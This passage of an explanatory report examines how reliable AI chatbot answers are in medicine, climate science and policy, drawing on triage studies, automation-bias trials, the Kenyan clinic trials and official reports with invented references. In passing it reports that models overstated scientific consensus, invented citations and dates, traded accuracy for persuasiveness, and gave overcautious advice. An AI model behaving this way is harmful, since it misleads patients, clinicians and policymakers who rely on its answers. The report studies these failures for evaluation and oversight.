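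Every free answer scored as a miss told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency room if a blood test was high or the symptoms returned. The scoring reduced this advice to "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 free answers rated 20 as safe and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case was an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and one doctor's view is not conclusive. But their results show that the rate of missed emergencies can more than double when only the format of the answer changes.

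Users cannot rely on a chatbot to signal doubt when it misses an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency came with high stated confidence.

### Cases of harm

Some people have come to harm after following a chatbot's advice. In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report on a 60-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet. For three months he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in such amounts. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not find out what the chatbot had told him or whether he had ignored a warning.

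Responsibility is even harder to establish in mental health. Healthcare Brew mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". The allegation alone does not establish responsibility, and a court would have to consider what else was happening in the person's life.

Such cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often. Nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and ignored the advice, or got good advice and avoided harm. A case of someone waiting too long to see a doctor is also less likely to reach a medical journal than a rare poisoning.

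Studies that find wrong answers do not show what happens when people rely on those answers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes a test in which only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions were correct. It notes that the researchers did not measure delayed treatment or actual misdiagnosis. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow chatbots' advice relied mostly on what participants said they would do.

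### People with poor access to care

A chatbot could help most where people would otherwise get no advice. About 70% of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. These figures show a need for advice but don't measure whether the answers meet it.

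*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* provides better evidence from a trial in China. The chatbot was developed with local people and tested with 2,113 participants in cities and rural areas across 11 provinces. Half used the chatbot and its lessons to prepare for a medical consultation, and the others had only the consultation. The first group scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness and the second 2.34. The lessons may explain part of the difference, and a leaflet or an hour of web searching might also have helped. Greater health awareness also doesn't necessarily lead to better health.

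The British trial is still the most direct evidence here on how language models compare with ordinary web search, and it favours search for identifying an illness. Such comparisons are getting harder to make because search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their links.

### Opinions on climate and policy

Climate and policy questions seldom involve an immediate decision like whether to call an ambulance, so experiments have mostly measured changes of opinion. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) had more than 3,000 people discuss climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Those who doubted climate change liked the conversation less than others, but moved further towards supporting climate action. People with extreme views tend to give milder answers when asked a second time, which may explain some of the change.

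In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so a chatbot answering an ordinary question about a carbon tax would probably have less effect. Still, Pradhan and colleagues found that chatbots can favour one side without such instructions. A user who has not asked for an argument may also be less on guard.

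Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence against their stated reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. That is encouraging when the evidence is right, but a model that argued from false evidence might also have a lasting effect on beliefs. All three experiments relied on what people reported in surveys, so they do not show whether anyone later voted differently or insulated their home.

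## What happens when doctors, scientists and officials rely on the answers?

Expertise only partly protects against wrong answers. In a 2025 trial, doctors trained to use AI made worse diagnoses when a model's advice contained errors. Clinicians in Kenya often failed to follow alerts that experts considered sound. Thirteen climate scientists caught serious overstatements in a model's draft, but they had five weeks and each other's help. Two official reports from 2025 contained invented references that outsiders found only after publication.

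### Doctors who get wrong advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone did better than both groups, and MAI-DxO later also outperformed generalist physicians.

Later trials were more encouraging. NEJM Clinician reports a study of 92 clinicians in which those with GPT-4 did better on five complex cases. Doctors in the NOHARM trial also did better with AI help. But neither trial exposed doctors to deliberately bad advice.

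Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan for their paper *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

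Doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time. These averages understate the effect of a single flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were error-free. If the second group did as well as the first on the error-free half, its diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the flawed half (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

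Even so, most of the flawed recommendations did not lead to a wrong diagnosis. One reason may be that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial also had no group working without a model, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Without that group, the trial also cannot show whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

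A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with its benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may work less well in practice, where the other models might make the same mistakes as the model they rate. In the trial, the researchers had planted the errors, so there was no reason to expect the other models to share them.

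Experience also helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast), each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
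|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a language model, and included no written argument that a radiologist could check. But the experiment shows that even specialists working in their own field can defer to a confident suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer more as a suggestion becomes harder to check.

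The trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence that doctors do not copy a model's advice wholesale in ordinary work. Some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the researchers did little better than chance at telling from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have decided anyway.

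### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs automatically and leaves all decisions to the officer. Each time the officer completes a key part of the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to open, and red produces a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

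In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

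By a rough calculation from the published figures, the share of visits with a treatment error started high, at about 57%, and fell to 49%. Even when the tool's last check of the treatment was green, the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits. The exact rates are uncertain because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

At first, many clinicians did not act on the warnings. The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits initially ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached the clinicians who could see the warnings and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about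 40%.

Penda's safety reports include two deaths that proper use of the tool might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool recommended oxygen, but its warnings did not always display at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. None of the reports described advice that actively caused harm.

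The panel judged care from written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also funded the study and helped analyse it. In follow-up calls, which only about four in ten patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

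### Did the patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

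| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the tool group's patients but 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, although a small one is still possible and a large one is unlikely.

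In a review of notes from 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the roughly four cents it cost to run the model.

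The tool may also have helped less because the officers often did not fully follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified 72% of the time.

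At Penda, rejecting good advice was the more common mistake. The problem in Qazi and colleagues' trial was almost the opposite, because half of the recommendations for one group were wrong and deferring to them was dangerous. Trusting every answer works well with a tool that is right 92% of the time and badly with one that is right half of the time, so neither trial supports a general rule to trust models more or less.

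Averages can also hide large benefits to individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. The clinical officer said she would have missed the problem "on any other day" and credited the tool with the referral that led to a diagnosis of heart disease. Such a benefit could be real but too rare to change the average. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

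The benefit of model advice may be hard to show in primary care, because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup has registered a trial of model advice for 1,000 intensive-care patients in the United States, who are much sicker. The trial has no results yet, and its main measure is medical errors, not survival.

### Scientists assessing an ocean current

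Buck and colleagues tested what happens when experts have more time. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to assess the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards through the Atlantic. The researchers chose a subject on which claims are hard to verify, because observations, evidence from the distant past and climate models disagree about how stable the system is. The scientists had extensive experience leading IPCC and similar reports, but only a minority had published on this subject.

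The assistant wrote an outline, which the scientists revised. It then drafted the full report using a collection of about 1,660 papers, and small groups of scientists reworked each section. The assistant combined the sections, and four scientists made the final revisions. The group went through 104 versions and logged 46 hours and 33 minutes, or about three and a half hours each. The report is about 8,000 words long and draws on 79 papers.

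Some of the scientists' corrections changed what the report would tell a government.

| The model's draft | The scientists' version |
|---|---|
| Scientists agree that the circulation is weakening, in large part because of human activity. | Several kinds of evidence suggest that it may have weakened since the mid-20th century. |
| There is medium confidence that it has weakened since pre-industrial times. | Measurements confirm a weakening early this century, but there is low confidence that human activity alone explains a long-term decline. |
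| The report covers knowledge up to late 2023 or early 2024. | The report covers knowledge up to the latest evidence it includes. (The model had invented the dates.) |

The draft had also left out evidence, including ocean temperature and salinity measurements, that the circulation has been more stable than scientists used to think. Its account was simpler than the evidence supports, but a reader without this background would have had little reason to question it.

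Buck and colleagues credit the scientists with 58.3% of the final report because 168 of its 288 sentences expressed no idea from the model's draft of the full report. The scientists decided what to add, but they didn't necessarily type those sentences themselves. The model generated about 80% of the revisions, often on a scientist's instructions.

The study also reports that the final version retained 94% of the draft's sentences. This is not an accuracy rate either, because a sentence counted as retained if its theme survived, even when the scientists had changed its meaning. The claim of scientific agreement in the table's first row is one of the paper's examples of a draft sentence and its revision.

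The time savings are plausible but unproven. Most of the scientists who gave an estimate thought such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies the assistant made them two to four times faster. Seven of the 13 estimated a speedup of two to three times, but four estimated more than ten, which would mean the report would have taken over 465 hours without the assistant. No group did the same work without AI, and the log may have missed work done outside the tool. The report was also unfinished, since none of the scientists considered it ready for peer review and two thought it needed a significant overhaul.

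A bigger limitation is that the 13 scientists assessed their own report, and the study describes no outside review of it. They also co-wrote the paper with the Google staff who built the assistant. An error that all 13 missed would not appear in the results. Four of them felt that the first draft had narrowed their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral. A group that started without a draft might have chosen different evidence, but testing this would require a comparison group.

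### Invented references in official reports

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cost 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000). Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in the report and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). The errors included references to academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

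After a journalist asked about the references, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations emailed Deloitte to say that the allegations were serious and ask for a response that day. In another email, it asked the firm to check every reference and said it expected a "personal assurance" that someone would verify the corrected report before it reached the department. Either organisation could have made these checks before publication.

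Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The revised version removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, replaced the reference list and corrected typing errors. NDTV quotes Rudge as complaining that, in some places, the new version replaced a false source with five, six or more different ones rather than a single real one. This suggests that some claims were never based on a particular piece of evidence.

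A commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., produced the "Make America Healthy Again" report about chronic disease in American children. In May 2025, reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the more than 500 studies it cited did not seem to exist (Kennard and Manto, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*). A researcher listed as an author of one paper said she had not written it (CBS News, *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report cites nonexistent studies*).

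Unlike Deloitte, the US government has not confirmed that AI produced the faulty references. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. PolitiFact considers AI the likely cause, and the errors are consistent with that, because models often attach real researchers' names to invented papers. But people can also invent or garble references, so this case is weaker evidence about language models than the Australian one.

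Within hours, the White House had replaced all seven references, five with completely different sources and two with real studies by the same authors, according to NOTUS. A health department spokesperson said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". That is a poor defence, because a conclusion that stays the same whichever study is cited for it was probably not based on the study.

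Replacing the references did not fix the report. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, found that the corrections introduced new errors. Several researchers whose real studies appeared in the report also argued that their work did not support its conclusions. Checking that every source exists would have caught the seven invented papers but not these misreadings.

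A quick spot check would probably have missed even the invented papers. With seven false references among 500, someone who checked 20 at random would have had only about a one in four chance of finding any. Both cases came to light because outsiders read the reports closely, and less prominent documents attract fewer such readers. The cases therefore show that invented references can get through official review, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

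### Who checks, how long they have and what they learn

| | Who checked the model's work | Time available | Feedback on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers at Penda | The officer treating the patient | A typical visit of about 11 minutes in the 2026 trial | The patient may get worse or come back, but most recover anyway |
| Climate scientists | Thirteen experts, who also checked each other | Five weeks, with about three and a half hours logged each | Colleagues' comments during the work, but no quick test of the conclusions |
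| Officials publishing a report | The organisations that wrote and published it, then outsiders | No last-minute patient decision, but publication came before a full check | Public criticism after publication |

In primary care, doctors get only weak feedback on their decisions, even when they find out what happened to their patients. Only about 2% of the patients in Agweyu and colleagues' trial had a treatment failure, so a clinician who made a poor decision would usually see the patient recover.

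A clinician who judges a model's advice by patient satisfaction could mistake bad advice for good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted medicine they did not need and were satisfied when they got it.

The scientists had the best conditions for catching errors because they expected the assistant to make mistakes, had time to look for them, and could ask a colleague who knew a different part of the subject. One of them added provocative papers to see how the assistant and the other authors would respond. Officials who commission a report may have none of these advantages, especially if they don't know that its authors used AI.

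These conditions probably mattered more than the checkers' scientific expertise. The NASA scientists were experts too, but nine of the ten missed invented citation details when they read alone and without a checklist.

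## What reduces the harm from wrong answers?

Every safeguard catches some kinds of error and misses others. A model that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer mistakes but also withholds some correct answers. Asking the same model again often produces the same mistake. Checking with a different model works slightly better, provided that a strong model makes the final decision. Expert review helps most when the model is often wrong, but it can do more harm than good when the model is nearly always right. Rules in the United States and the European Union are stricter for medical software than for ordinary chatbots.

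### Declining to answer

A developer can set a model to answer only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold, which should reduce guessing. The model in the calibration example got 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 24 of 40 right at 60%. If it withheld the 40 less confident answers, its users would avoid 16 of the 28 wrong answers but lose 24 right ones.

Having a model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold makes sense for drug doses but makes little sense for questions where a mistake would do little harm, so the threshold should rise with the stakes. The 12 wrong answers that remain are the ones the model was most confident in, and readers may trust them more because the model sometimes declines.

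Abstention also does little to prevent omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. An answer can leave out a test that the patient needs even when high confidence in each of its statements is justified.

### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can help if its errors are random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right on each attempt, independently of the others. The majority answer from five attempts will be right 84% of the time. But if the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

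In practice, a model's repeated attempts at the same question are far from independent, which is why repetition barely helped with counter-intuitive policy questions. Asking more than once is still useful because conflicting answers suggest that the model is uncertain, but getting the same answer each time is only weak evidence that it is right.

### Having models check one another

A different model may not share the first one's mistakes. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested three ways of combining leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

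- a model revised its own answer;
- a second model revised the first model's answer;
- several models answered separately and another combined their answers.

The score reflected both how much of an answer's advice was appropriate and how much of the appropriate advice it included, with severe errors weighted 24 times as heavily as mild ones. When the same model finished the work, teams that included other models scored 2.6 percentage points higher than teams in which that model reviewed its own work.

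The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models. A weak reviewer can delete a good recommendation as easily as a bad one. Some combinations did no better than the best single model, and Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without considering their order or strength can make the advice worse.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a benefit from having models deliberate in councils. It compared 12 single models with three councils of four models each, including a chair, on 100 written cases of eye disease. The idea is that disagreement between models exposes errors that one model would miss, but this can't work when all the models have learned the same mistake.

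Models check answers more reliably when they are given specific things to look for. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each model scored consistently, so the models were apparently using different standards. In NOHARM, the model judge only had to decide whether an answer included each action on an expert list, and its agreement with doctors was about 0.80. The studies used different tasks and measures, but the gap is large enough to favour asking a second model "Does this plan include a follow-up appointment?" over "How safe is this plan from 1 to 10?"

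### Checking citations and asking for missing facts

Software can easily check whether a source exists. A link-checking tool cut the share of dead links to under 1% in Rao and colleagues' test, and a similar check would probably have caught the invented papers in the Australian and American government reports before publication.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. In an early version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4 disagreed with a panel of doctors on about 12% of statements. That is accurate enough for deciding which citations a person should read first, but not for approving a medical guideline or a government report. Neither check shows whether the source is sound, or whether the model left out a study that contradicts it.

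A model can reason perfectly from an incomplete description and still give bad advice, so missing facts need a different remedy. The best evidence for prompting users for more detail comes from Google's SymptomAI, where versions that drew out more information were more accurate than one that let the user lead the conversation.

More conversation does not help by itself. In the NOHARM trial, doctors who used the AI sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. They already had the written case, whereas a patient may not know that the suddenness of a headache matters. Questions to the patient are useful when the answers could change the advice, but some patients won't be able to answer them, for example if asked for their blood oxygen level.

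### When expert review is worth it

The value of expert review depends on how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers if reviewers made 2% of the right ones wrong. Its two error rates are close to the highest and lowest shares of cases with potential for severe harm in NOHARM. The other figures are invented.

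| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 200 | 50 | 15 |
| 25% | 30% | 75 | 175 | 15 |
| 3% | 80% | 24 | 6 | 19 |
| 3% | 30% | 9 | 21 | 19 |

With the weaker model, even a careless reviewer does much more good than harm. With the stronger one, the careless reviewer catches nine errors and creates 19. Review reduces the number of errors only if

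error rate × share caught > (1 − error rate) × share spoiled.

The reviewer must therefore catch more than about 65% of the stronger model's errors (0.97 × 0.02 / 0.03), but only 6% of the weaker model's. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a reviewer who catches one fatal mistake may be worth having even if they introduce several minor ones.

Reviewers may well fall short of 65%. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when they saw a wrong suggestion. As models improve, reviewers will also see fewer errors and may become less watchful. It probably makes more sense for experts to concentrate on high-stakes answers, and on those that another check has flagged, than to approve everything.

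Reviewers can also leave out good advice. In the NOHARM trial, 101 American doctors each handled six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they chose. They did better with AI, but often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4. This calculation was made after the fact, and doctors who accept everything would also accept the model's mistakes. At Penda Health, too, clinicians often did not fully follow sound warnings.

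### Rules for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain software for health professionals in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
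3. It supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends for the fourth condition that developers state which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. This is a sensible response to overreliance, but it relies on the professional having time to review the evidence. It also relies on the model's stated reasons being the ones that led to its advice, and often they are not.

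The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The FDA will now accept software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge this. The revision also removed most of the wording that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, but at least one passage still denies it, so a company selling a tool for emergency rooms can't be sure which rules apply. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) observes that the text does not specifically mention AI.

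The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. In health, these include systems that rank emergency patients by urgency and the AI in many medical devices. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, achieve suitable accuracy and make human oversight possible, including by helping users stay alert to overreliance. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

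Most questions people ask a general chatbot fall outside these duties. The provider must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI system, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for an answer about chest pain or a carbon tax. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A poorly reviewed report with invented references could therefore appear without any disclosure.

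American and European device rules also depend heavily on what the maker intends the software to do, so a product sold for diagnosis can face stricter rules than a general chatbot that gives the same answer.

### Models in official assessments

*The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) recommends that the IPCC use AI to find and sort studies, with experts still judging their quality and weighing conflicting results. The IPCC has a strong reason to use AI, because its authors can no longer read all the research. The paper cites evidence that IPCC reports covered about 60% of the indexed climate studies in the first assessment and about 15% in the sixth.

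The rules for the IPCC's next special report, on cities, follow a similar division. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) describes them. A scientific committee prepared this document for a workshop, and the panel has not endorsed it. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organizing data if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write the assessment, draw conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A table lists which uses are permitted, which need caution and which are prohibited. Every chapter team must declare its use of AI, and support staff check the submitted text for AI use and plagiarism.

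These rules would have prohibited the method used in the ocean-current trial, in which a Gemini-based assistant wrote the first draft. That draft overstated how much scientists agree, so the caution is reasonable. But a declaration shows only where AI was used, and authors can still misread papers without using AI.

The IPCC document overstates AI's limits when it says AI "cannot" do certain tasks, such as assigning the IPCC's confidence ratings, because of limits that gradual improvement will not remove. In Lu's test, the best model matched about two-thirds of those ratings when given the evidence. That is too unreliable for an official report, but it doesn't prove that later models will fail. A better reason to leave the ratings to people is that governments need named experts who can defend them.

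The UN Environment Programme was similarly strict with its latest Global Environment Outlook, a worldwide environmental assessment. It barred contributors from putting AI-generated text directly into their manuscripts and required prior approval and public disclosure of any other use of AI.

A comprehensive AI policy for the IPCC would need the agreement of its member governments. In *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue that this will be difficult because the reports also build political agreement about the science. An AI system might summarize the literature well and still weaken that agreement if governments don't trust how the text was produced.

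In March 2026, the governments postponed a review of the IPCC's general procedures to future sessions, according to *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that their next session, in October, ended without agreement on a publication timeline or a budget. Guidance for each report's authors is therefore likely to matter more than a general policy for some time.

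### The cost of strict limits

A rule that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice can also stop it from giving good advice to someone who has no doctor to ask. NOHARM offers some support for this. Even the worst recent model was safer than doing nothing, so in cases like those, a ban that left people with no advice would do more harm than the model.

However, people without a doctor usually search the web, ask a relative or visit a pharmacist. In the British trial, people who used their normal sources did at least as well as those using chatbots. The NOHARM cases also came from doctors, who had examined the patients and knew which facts to include. The case for access to models is therefore strongest where the model is accurate, the user can supply the right facts and the alternatives are poor.

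Excessive caution also does more harm where care is far away. Telling everyone with a headache to go to hospital is a nuisance in a city, but in a remote village it may cost a family a day's wages, and they may later ignore the same advice when it is right. A chatbot that can't safely name a cause can still list the symptoms that need urgent care, ask for the missing fact that matters most, and suggest a nurse or helpline the person can reach.
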